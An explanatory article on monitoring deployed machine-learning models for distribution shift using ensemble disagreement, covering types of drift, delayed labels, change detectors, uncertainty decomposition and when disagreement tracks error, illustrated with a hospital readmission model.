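# Detecting distribution shift in deployed models from the disagreement of an ensemble

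## Why deployed models are monitored without labels

Developers fit a machine-learning model to past data and then use it on new data, which works as long as the new data resemble the old. When the data change, which statisticians call distribution shift, the model keeps producing predictions in the same format and often with the same confidence, so developers cannot tell from a single prediction whether the model has become less accurate. They can monitor the model by comparing its predictions with the correct answers, or labels, but in many settings the labels come too late to be useful or never come. One alternative is to run several models on the same inputs and raise an alarm when the amount of disagreement among them changes.

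Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients should get a follow-up call. On the day a patient goes home, the model uses the patient's record (age, diagnoses, laboratory values, earlier admissions) to estimate the probability that the patient will return within 30 days. The record is the input, X. Whether the patient returns within 30 days is the label, Y, and the hospital cannot be sure of it until the 30 days are over.

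The problem at this invented hospital is common. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found significant shifts due to changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory assays, and its monitoring used no labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

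### Concept drift, covariate shift and real drift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome. Concept drift is a change in this distribution over time: P(X,Y) at one moment differs from P(X,Y) at a later one. Since

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

there are two places where the change can occur. P(X) describes which patients the hospital treats. P(Y|X) describes how likely a patient with a given record is to return.

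Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward. It now discharges many more people over 75, but a 78-year-old with a given record is exactly as likely to return as before.

Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose the city starts sending nurses to visit patients at home after they leave the hospital. The patients and their records are similar to before, but fewer patients are readmitted. The model's predicted probabilities of readmission are now too high, though every input looks normal.

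Whether a change counts as real drift or as a change in P(X) depends partly on the model's inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths on patients from before the vaccine, which would "dangerously overestimate" the risk afterwards. If the inputs don't include vaccination status, this is real drift, because the same patient record now corresponds to a lower risk. If they do include it, much of the change is in P(X), because vaccinated patients now appear in the data.

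Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" and "data drift". The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for real drift. Dolin and colleagues do this. Many authors also list label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, such as the seasonal rise and fall of flu. But P(Y) is determined by P(X) and P(Y|X), so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.

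### How drift unfolds

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift by when it starts and when it is complete. In an abrupt drift these points coincide, as when a hospital changes its coding system on a Monday and that day's records differ from Sunday's. In a gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In an incremental drift a single distribution moves in small steps, as when the population around the hospital ages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) adds recurring drift, in which an earlier distribution returns after an interval, as happens at a hospital every winter.

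An abrupt change can cause gradual drift. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 input features to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care within a year. One feature is the patient's last value of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood tests. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *A global log for medical AI* that the feature's distribution then shifted slowly over the next 18 months, presumably because a patient's last value changes only when the patient is tested again. Clalit detected the shift in mid-2023 by monitoring the model's inputs.

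The pattern of drift affects the choice of detector. Comparing this week's data with last week's easily finds a sudden step, but it may miss a slow incremental drift every week, even after the data have moved far from where they started.

### Shift and harmful shift

The LDH drift changed the data but had little effect on the predictions. In a retrospective simulation, Noori and colleagues found that after 18 months the new kit would have moved the absolute risk score by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about one patient in a hundred. Data change all the time, and much of the change is harmless, as *Failing Loudly* (2018) pointed out early on. The hospital needs to know about a harmful shift, one that lowers the accuracy of the deployed model.

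Covariate shift can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Suppose the model's forecast (will return, will not return) is right for 95% of patients under 75 and for 80% of those older. If 30% of patients are in the older group, overall accuracy is 90.5%. The geriatric ward raises that share to 60%, and accuracy falls to 86%. If the ward had closed instead, leaving 10% of patients in the older group, accuracy would have risen to 93.5%. The model and the relation between records and outcomes are the same in all three cases.

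Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove the general statement. Let p₀ be the distribution before the shift and p₁ the one after it, let r = p₁/p₀ be the factor by which the shift makes a given case more or less common, and let ℓ be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then

accuracy before − accuracy after = E₀[(r − 1) · ℓ],

where E₀ is the average over the old distribution. (The formula assumes that every case that can occur after the shift could also occur before it.) Wherever the model is right, ℓ is zero and the term vanishes. The loss of accuracy therefore depends only on whether the cases the model gets wrong become more common. In the hospital, mistakes on older patients rise from 6% of all cases to 12%, mistakes on younger ones fall from 3.5% to 2%, and the difference is the 4.5 points of lost accuracy.

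Nguyen and colleagues also measured accuracy on 14 benchmark shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a margin that allows for sampling error, and by this definition half the shifts were benign. The changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 83.5 points to a rise of 9.4. On the dataset closest to the running example, which concerns the readmission of diabetes patients, accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

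Dolin and colleagues therefore use separate statistical tests for whether the distribution has changed at all and whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance that the user sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, go further and argue that a sensible alarm should ignore benign shifts altogether, which is surely what a hospital would want. However, their method needs at least some true labels.

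### Late labels

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. For insurance claims and many clinical predictions it can last months or years.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how late labels affect a drift detector for a mental health model. The detector raises an alarm when the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) drops by more than 5% from its baseline. The simulated drift runs for 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. With labels a week late, alerts lag the drift by several steps. With labels a month late, the detector never fires. The month-late result follows almost directly from the simulation's length, since a month is about 18 of the 20 steps and hardly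 any labels from the drift arrive before the end, but a hospital predicting a 30-day outcome faces the same delay. In the same experiment, monitors that don't use labels gave no reliable signal either, while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

Using the labels that have arrived so far does not solve the problem, because a patient who returns on day three is labeled that day, while one who stays well is not labeled until day 30. After a week, the hospital has labels only for those of that week's patients who came back. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, similarly warns that an error calculated from incomplete sales figures can be misleadingly low.

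### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can follow the model's errors, its inputs or its outputs.

Errors are the most direct evidence, because accuracy is what the hospital cares about. But an error monitor needs labels, and the wait for them adds to the time the monitor takes to detect a change. It can also miss a change in the data that has not yet reduced accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found performance alone to be a poor proxy for data drift, though missing such a change matters little if harm is the only concern.

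An input monitor compares recent records with a stored sample of earlier ones. It needs no labels and can run on the day of discharge, which is how Clalit found its new test kit. According to Khan and Sadaoui, such monitors may need a lot of data, can be expensive to run and are more prone to false alarms. The underlying problem is that an input monitor has no information about which changes matter to the model, so a change in a feature that the model barely uses can set it off.

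An output monitor tracks the distribution of predicted risks or the model's confidence in its predictions. *TRIAGE*, on the evaluation of clinical AI, recommends tracking both when labels are late. An output monitor is as fast as an input monitor and follows a few numbers per patient instead of 48 features. More importantly, the model has already weighted the inputs by their influence on the prediction, so a change in an input the model ignores does not affect the outputs.

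The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that monitoring a model's outputs reduces false alarms but still leaves many. One of their baselines tracks the probability that the model gives to its top answer. Another, D-MMD, tests for any change in distribution. Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, the output monitor raises an alarm in 95% of trials and D-MMD in 94%. Averaged over the seven benign shifts, the output monitor raises an alarm in 55% of trials and D-MMD in 83%.

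When labels are available but hard to obtain, the hospital can also use a label-free monitor to decide when to request them. Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, tried this on a stream of forest-cover data, requesting labels and retraining only after an alarm. An input monitor halved the number of labels compared with retraining every 5,000 samples, with slightly higher accuracy. A monitor that trains a second model to imitate the first, and raises an alarm when the imitation fails, needed labels for only 3% of the stream. Its accuracy was between that of regular retraining and that of no retraining. They used one dataset for this test and caution that results may differ elsewhere.

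Input and output monitors both miss real drift that doesn't change the inputs, as with the home visits by nurses. A fixed model computes its outputs from its inputs, so its outputs don't change either. In Solozobov's experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, label-free monitoring caught every covariate shift but missed the real drift that occurred without any change in the inputs.

### False alarms and detection delay

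Whatever a monitor watches, it produces a sequence of numbers, and a change detector has to detect when that sequence has changed. The detector can raise a false alarm, signalling a drift when none has occurred, or it can be slow to signal a real one. The detection delay is the number of inputs between the start of a drift and the alarm. Statisticians usually express the risk of false alarms as the mean time to a false alarm while nothing is changing, or as its reciprocal, the false alarm rate.

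Reducing one of these tends to increase the other, and a coin example shows why. In *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022), a coin lands heads with probability 1/5 until toss 10,000 and with probability 1/4 afterward. In the hospital's case, each toss is a patient, and heads means that the model rates the patient as high-risk. The classical detector CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Each head adds ln(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.223, each tail subtracts about 0.065, and the total resets to zero whenever it would go negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

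Before the change the total tends to sink, but a lucky run of heads can push it up. After the change it rises by about 0.0074 per toss on average, so it takes roughly 3,000 tosses to reach a threshold of 22 and roughly 800 to reach a threshold of 6. At 100 discharges a day, that is a month against eight days. But the lower threshold causes more false alarms, because a lucky run reaches 6 far more easily than 22. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the mean time to a false alarm grows roughly exponentially. Every threshold still trades delay against false alarms, because it takes time to gather enough evidence to distinguish a change from luck.

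Smaller shifts take longer to detect. For a detector that tracks the model's losses, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) found that the average delay varies with the inverse square of the increase in loss, so a shift that raises the loss half as much takes about four times as long to detect. Published delays often leave out the drifts that the detector missed, so a detector that catches only the easy ones will look fast. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore advise reading their measure of delay alongside the share of drifts detected.

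### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that are trained for the same task and whose predictions on the same input can be compared. Members trained separately often agree on data similar to their training data and disagree on data unlike it. Nguyen and colleagues trace this observation through several earlier methods. A rise in disagreement might therefore reveal unfamiliar patients on the day they go home.

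## How the disagreement of an ensemble is measured

Two copies of the same model give the same prediction for every patient, including patients unlike those in the training data. The hospital therefore has to build an ensemble whose members differ before it can measure their disagreement.

### Where the differences between members come from

The simplest way to make the networks in an ensemble differ is to train each with a different random seed, which changes its initial weights and the order of its training data. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble of three networks this way in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*.

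Members can also train on different data. In bagging, each member trains on its own random sample of the records, drawn with replacement. When records arrive one at a time, there is no complete dataset to sample from, so each member instead draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean λ and trains on the new record that many times. With λ = 1, a member has about a 37% chance of skipping any given record. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) raises λ when the current error is high, so that members learn faster. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (Varshney and Torra, 2023) trains networks on samples that have no records in common. Random forests also vary the features. Each decision tree chooses its splits from random subsets of the inputs, so one tree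 may rely on age and another on earlier admissions.

A single trained network can also produce several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and if it stays on at prediction time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer. SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training and draws new sets of weights from it. In the formulas below, each pass or draw counts as a member of the ensemble.

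These members take less compute to produce, but they tend to resemble one another. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), reports that dropout and standard SWAG stay close to a single solution of the training problem, while networks trained separately reach different ones. Even full networks can be too similar if they share a starting point. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights and found far less disagreement than among networks trained from scratch. A hospital that fine-tunes one public model five times may therefore have very little disagreement to monitor.

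### Votes and probabilities

Suppose the ensemble has M members, and member m gives a patient the probability pₘ of returning within 30 days. If pₘ is above 0.5, the member votes "will return". For two members a and b and a window of K patients, the vote disagreement rate is

d(a,b) = (1/K) · Σᵢ 1[ŷₐ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ_b(xᵢ)],

where ŷₐ(xᵢ) is a's vote on patient i, and the bracket counts 1 if the votes differ and 0 if they match. Averaging over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs of members gives one number for the ensemble. Sá Neves and colleagues keep the separate rates for all the pairs and compare their distribution between two windows.

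The disagreement rate depends on how common each vote is. Two members that vote independently, each predicting a return for 5% of patients, disagree on 9.5% of patients (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If each predicts a return for 20%, they disagree on 32%. The kappa statistic corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

Votes also hide how far apart the probabilities are. Members at 0.49 and 0.51 disagree, while members at 0.51 and 0.99 agree. The variance of the predicted probabilities keeps that information:

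V = (1/M) · Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the members' average probability.

In regression, where the model predicts a number such as the length of a stay, the usual measure is the standard deviation of the members' predictions. If each member predicts both a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² around it, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The first part is the noise that the members predict in the outcome, and the second is their disagreement, measured only by comparing their means. Suppose one member predicts a stay of either 2 or 10 days with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve around 6 days with a standard deviation of 4. Both predictions have a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, so this formula gives a disagreement of zero. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends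 mutual information in such cases, because it depends on the whole shape of each prediction.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For probabilities p(c) over classes c,

H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) · log₂ p(c),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. An ensemble has two entropies:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction;
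- average member entropy = (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ), the average of the members' own entropies.

Mutual information is the difference between them:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ).

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. The name comes from a thought experiment in which we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction. Mutual information measures how much that label reveals about which member it came from.

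Here are five patients, each with predictions from the same four members. The entropies and the mutual information are in bits.

| Probabilities of return | Vote disagreement | Variance | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
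| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

For the first patient, every member gives 0.5. The average is 0.5, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. For the second patient, two members are certain that the patient will return and two are certain that the patient will not. The average is again 0.5 and predictive entropy is again 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is zero, so mutual information is 1 bit. Four of the six pairs of members disagree.

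The last two rows show that vote disagreement can be misleading. The fourth patient has the same vote disagreement as the second, although the members' probabilities for the fourth are almost equal. The fifth patient has no vote disagreement, although the members' probabilities differ more than they do for the fourth.

Variance and mutual information rank these patients in the same order, and for small differences they are nearly interchangeable. As *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) recounts, Smith and Gal linked the two by expanding the logarithm. With two classes the leading term gives

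mutual information ≈ V / (2 · ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)),

which comes to 0.029 bits for the fourth patient, the same as the exact value to three decimals. Because p̄(1 − p̄) is smallest near 0 and 1, a given variance produces more mutual information when the average prediction is near certainty.

### Ambiguity in the data and ignorance in the models

The first two patients illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data, where the record is consistent with either outcome and more training data would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the models have not learned, and more data could reduce it. When every member gives 0.5, the natural reading is that the uncertainty is aleatoric. When two members are certain of one answer and two of the other, at least two are badly wrong, and more patients of this kind in the training data would probably have resolved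 the disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, uses the same contrast.

The standard interpretation therefore takes average member entropy as the aleatoric part of predictive entropy and mutual information as the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers the corresponding split of variance, in which p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) plus V. This gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the first patient and 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 for the second. A monitor meant to detect unfamiliar patients would use the epistemic part.

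The boundary between the two kinds depends on the model, though. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the features. Suppose patients who live alone return more often. If the record doesn't include living arrangements, the resulting variation is noise that more data of the same kind won't remove, but if the hospital adds that field, a model can learn from it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the boundary can move even when the predictions stay the same. If the hospital plans to deploy one member of the ensemble but doesn't know which, the members' disagreement is uncertainty about the model. If it deploys their average as a single model, there is no uncertainty about which model to use, so all of the predictive entropy counts as aleatoric.

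Mutual information is also an odd measure of ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a model with no information about a patient, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as ambiguity. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the only plausible probabilities are 0 and 1, although someone who has ruled out everything in between knows a good deal. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. That is a serious objection if the aim is to quantify ignorance, but less so for a drift monitor, which needs a number that changes when the patient population changes.

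### How cleanly the formulas separate the two

On real data, the two parts are often correlated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 12 methods that produce several predictions per input, including ensembles, dropout and SWAG. On the image collection ImageNet, the rank correlation between average member entropy and mutual information was at least 0.78 for all 12. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet.

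De Jong and colleagues object that a correlation between estimates of ambiguity and ignorance proves nothing by itself, because good estimates must correlate if the two really do occur together. They instead changed one at a time. Shrinking the training set should increase only ignorance, and shuffling some of the training labels should increase only ambiguity. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information had a correlation of about 0.97 with the accuracy lost from smaller training sets, and only 0.015 with the accuracy lost from shuffled labels. Average member entropy was much worse at separating the two. It followed the shuffled labels almost perfectly, but it also had a correlation of 0.947 with training-set size.

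This supports using disagreement as a signal, since mutual information is the part that worked. How well it works depends on how the members were trained. The correlation between mutual information and label noise was 0.985 in the ensemble fine-tuned from shared pretrained weights, against 0.312 in a comparable ensemble trained from scratch. That may explain some of the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, whose networks were also pretrained. However, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites work by Tomov and colleagues (2025) in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random once the data were truly ambiguous. Hospital readmission is surely that kind of problem, since similar patients often have different outcomes.

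These experiments mostly changed the training data, whereas a deployed ensemble has fixed training data and changing inputs. In a small test closer to that situation, Wimmer and colleagues trained ten networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then ran them on irregular polygons. Mutual information rose, as it should, but so did average member entropy. Part of the uncertainty caused by the unfamiliar shapes was therefore counted as ambiguity, and a monitor that tracks only mutual information would miss that part.

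The size of the ensemble also limits how high mutual information can be for a given predictive entropy. If three of four members give a patient a zero probability of returning and the fourth gives 0.1, predictive entropy is 0.17 bits, of which 0.12 is average member entropy and only 0.05 is mutual information. Most of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity, although three of the four predictions have zero entropy. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that with two classes, no other set of four predictions with the same predictive entropy has higher mutual information. For an ensemble of M members, the limit applies where average member entropy is at most 1/M bits, so it weakens as members are added.

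Large neural networks tend to be very confident, which puts many of their predictions in this restricted region. In the same experiments, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters. The share was higher in larger ensembles. A hospital that switches to bigger networks or adds one to its ensemble should therefore expect the average disagreement to change even if its patients haven't, and should measure a new baseline.

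Of the ways to create members, training them separately seems to best separate mutual information from average member entropy. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compared five-network ensembles against dropout and SWAG on three collections of medical images. They tested whether mutual information was better than average member entropy at detecting unfamiliar images, and whether average member entropy was better at predicting where doctors' annotations differ. The ensembles did best overall, but the two measures remained entangled, and mutual information was often tiny compared with average member entropy.

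### Predictive entropy under the name of disagreement

Many papers on drift detection introduce an ensemble by describing how its members' predictions differ, and then monitor predictive entropy. Varshney and Torra write that "the variance of the output can be interpreted as the model uncertainty", but their method uses Shannon entropy. Winter and colleagues average the members' predictions and pass the entropy of the average to ADWIN, a change detector that compares the means of older and newer values. They say that entropy is the only uncertainty measure for classification that needs no labels. Some alternatives, such as the PU-index, do need labels, but variance and mutual information do not.

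The choice of measure affects which changes a monitor detects. Suppose that last month's patients were all like the first row of the table and this month's are all like the second. Predictive entropy stays at 1 bit, so a monitor that tracks it detects no change, while mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose instead that the hospital starts admitting patients whose outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, and all the members correctly give probabilities near 0.5. Predictive entropy rises, but the members still agree. An alarm might still be useful, because accuracy falls when more outcomes are unpredictable. But attributing the alarm to disagreement would be misleading, and retraining on more records of the same kind would not help.

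One exception is *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), which tracks disagreement on unlabeled data between the model that makes the predictions and a second model kept hidden from attackers. When reading a result about "ensemble uncertainty", it is worth checking which quantity the detector received.

### Members that keep learning

The discussion so far assumes that the members are frozen after training. If they are separately trained networks, a given record always produces the same disagreement, so a lasting change in average disagreement must come from a change in the inputs. Dropout and sampled weights add some randomness to the disagreement on each record. In many streaming systems, however, the members keep learning from new labels, so the same record can produce different disagreement at different times.

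The disagreement of such members can change without any drift. It may fall as they all see more data and settle on similar answers, or rise when one member updates and the others don't. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020) use this second effect in *Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble based on Region Drift Disagreement for Concept Drift Adaptation*. They give the members different settings for detecting drift, so that some adapt to a suspected change while others don't, and they measure diversity by whether the members agree that a region of the data has changed.

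Researchers have long studied ensemble diversity, usually to make predictions more accurate, but mostly on fixed datasets. Abassi (2019) notes in *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* that few studies cover evolving streams. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Minku and colleagues found that ensembles with low diversity make fewer errors before a drift, but highly diverse ones can do better after it. Diversity reduced the initial increase in error caused by the drift but did not speed up long-term recovery.

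*Ensemble Diversity in Evolving Data Streams* (2016) tested diversity as a drift signal. It adapted six diversity measures to streams and passed the most promising ones to the Page-Hinkley test, a change detector similar to CUSUM. Kappa, disagreement and double fault detected changes about as well as accuracy did. But double fault, the share of cases that two members both get wrong, requires labels, and streaming ensembles also need labels to keep learning. The result therefore does not show that the disagreement of frozen members would work as well without labels.

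Sá Neves and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates may be unreliable when models adapt continuously. Their method briefly trains copies of the ensemble on new data with deliberately flipped labels. They found that it worked reasonably well with small neural networks, but with decision trees that grow as data arrive, the disagreement was often too weak or too noisy to use. They attribute this to the trees' rigidity, since such trees learn mainly by adding branches and barely adjust existing ones.

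A hospital whose deployed ensemble keeps learning could freeze a copy of it for monitoring. The copy's disagreement would then change only when the incoming patients change. But it would show how unfamiliar those patients are to the ensemble as it was when frozen, and the deployed ensemble may have learned about them since.

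## When disagreement tracks error

The hospital wants to know how often its model is wrong, but disagreement only measures how often the ensemble's members differ from one another. In principle, these two rates can be far apart. Two networks that each err on 10% of patients will never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but will disagree on 20% if they err on entirely different patients. In experiments with neural networks, however, the disagreement rate is often close to the error rate.

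### Two training runs

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two models trained on separate datasets disagree on about as many test examples as each gets wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this also holds, a little less exactly, when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. This is surprising because networks trained on the same examples might be expected to make the same mistakes. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with 10,000 training images, networks with different initial weights erred on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks also had different training data, they erred on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

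Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement exceeds error on many images, that the reverse is true on many others, and that the differences cancel out only over the whole test set. This rules out the explanation that some images are so easy that every network gets them right and the rest are so hard that every network guesses at random, because disagreement and error would then match on each image. Jiang and colleagues trace the cancellation to calibration.

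### The calibration condition

The share of members that vote for an outcome serves as the ensemble's predicted probability of that outcome. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the patients for whom a share q of members vote "will return", a share q do return. Jiang and colleagues prove that if an ensemble is calibrated on a dataset, the expected disagreement between two random members on that dataset equals the expected error of one random member.

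Take a group of patients for whom 80% of the members of a large ensemble vote "will return". Two random members disagree if the first votes "will return" and the second doesn't, or the other way round:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Suppose that 80% of these patients do return. A random member errs if the patient returns and the member voted against it, or if the patient stays well and the member voted for a return:

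0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The sums are the same because the outcomes have the same distribution as the votes, so a member differs from the truth as often as it differs from another member. At any other vote share q, both rates equal 2q(1 − q), so the equality also holds across all patients.

Now suppose the nurses' home visits begin, and only 60% of this group return. The records don't change, so disagreement stays at 0.32. But a random member now errs at a rate of

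0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the error of a random member, not of the majority vote. In this example the majority always votes "will return", so it is wrong for 20% of patients before the home visits and 40% after. A hospital that deploys the majority vote can't use the disagreement directly as an estimate of the vote's error rate.

The theorem applies to vote disagreement, not to mutual information. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that vote disagreement reflects total uncertainty, much as predictive entropy does. The theorem doesn't even require an ensemble. If a single model's probabilities are calibrated, two labels drawn at random from its prediction will differ as often as one such label is wrong. Mutual information, by contrast, is zero when every member correctly gives 0.5,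 even though half of those forecasts will be wrong.

### Where calibration breaks down

The ensemble has to be calibrated on the new data, and calibration on the old data doesn't guarantee this. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) notes that calibration can fail even on a subset of the data for which it held. Covariate shift alone can therefore break the equality between disagreement and error. Suppose 80% of members vote "will return" for every patient in a group, a third of whom are over 75. If 60% of the older patients and 90% of the younger ones return, 80% return overall, and the ensemble is calibrated. Then a geriatric ward opens, and the older share rises to two thirds. Only 70% of patients return, and a random member's error rises from 0.32 to 0.38, while disagreement stays at 0.32.

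Disagreement still approximately equals error under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except when the shift was from photos to cartoons, photos to sketches or sketches to photos. No one could have identified those three exceptions from the unlabeled pictures alone.

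Kirsch and Gal consider the argument circular because the hospital can't know that disagreement equals error on new data unless it knows that the ensemble is calibrated on that data. Checking calibration takes labels, and with labels the hospital could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues list this problem among their caveats.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose and was worse overall on the shifted data, the cases where it is most needed. The more general version of the theorem says that the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, so it allows a wide gap when calibration is poor.

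The actual gap between disagreement and error can be much smaller than the theorem allows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with different initial weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. In Kirsch and Gal's own tests, error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration deteriorated. This helps with monitoring, which only requires the two to rise together, not to be equal. But calibration doesn't explain why they rose together, so the theorem gives no assurance that they will on the next shift.

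When all members make the same mistake, the ensemble is as miscalibrated as it can be, because its unanimous vote amounts to a probability of 1 for a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmark questions, two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that detecting an error shared by a whole panel of automated judges requires an outside reference or further assumptions in addition to the judges' scores.

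### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy that doesn't assume calibration. It builds on an observation by Miller and colleagues. Take many models, and plot each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. For many shifts the points lie close to a straight line, once both accuracies have gone through the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

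Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b.

Baek and colleagues plotted agreement in the same way, with one point for each pair of networks. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope a and intercept b. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the hospital could estimate a and b from unlabeled new records and then apply them to its measured accuracy on old ones.

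For ImageNetV2, a newly collected counterpart of the ImageNet test set, their agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 84% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.994, which the line maps to 0.693, or an estimated accuracy of 75.6% on ImageNetV2. The line for true accuracy, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 73.6%, so the estimate is about 2 points too high.

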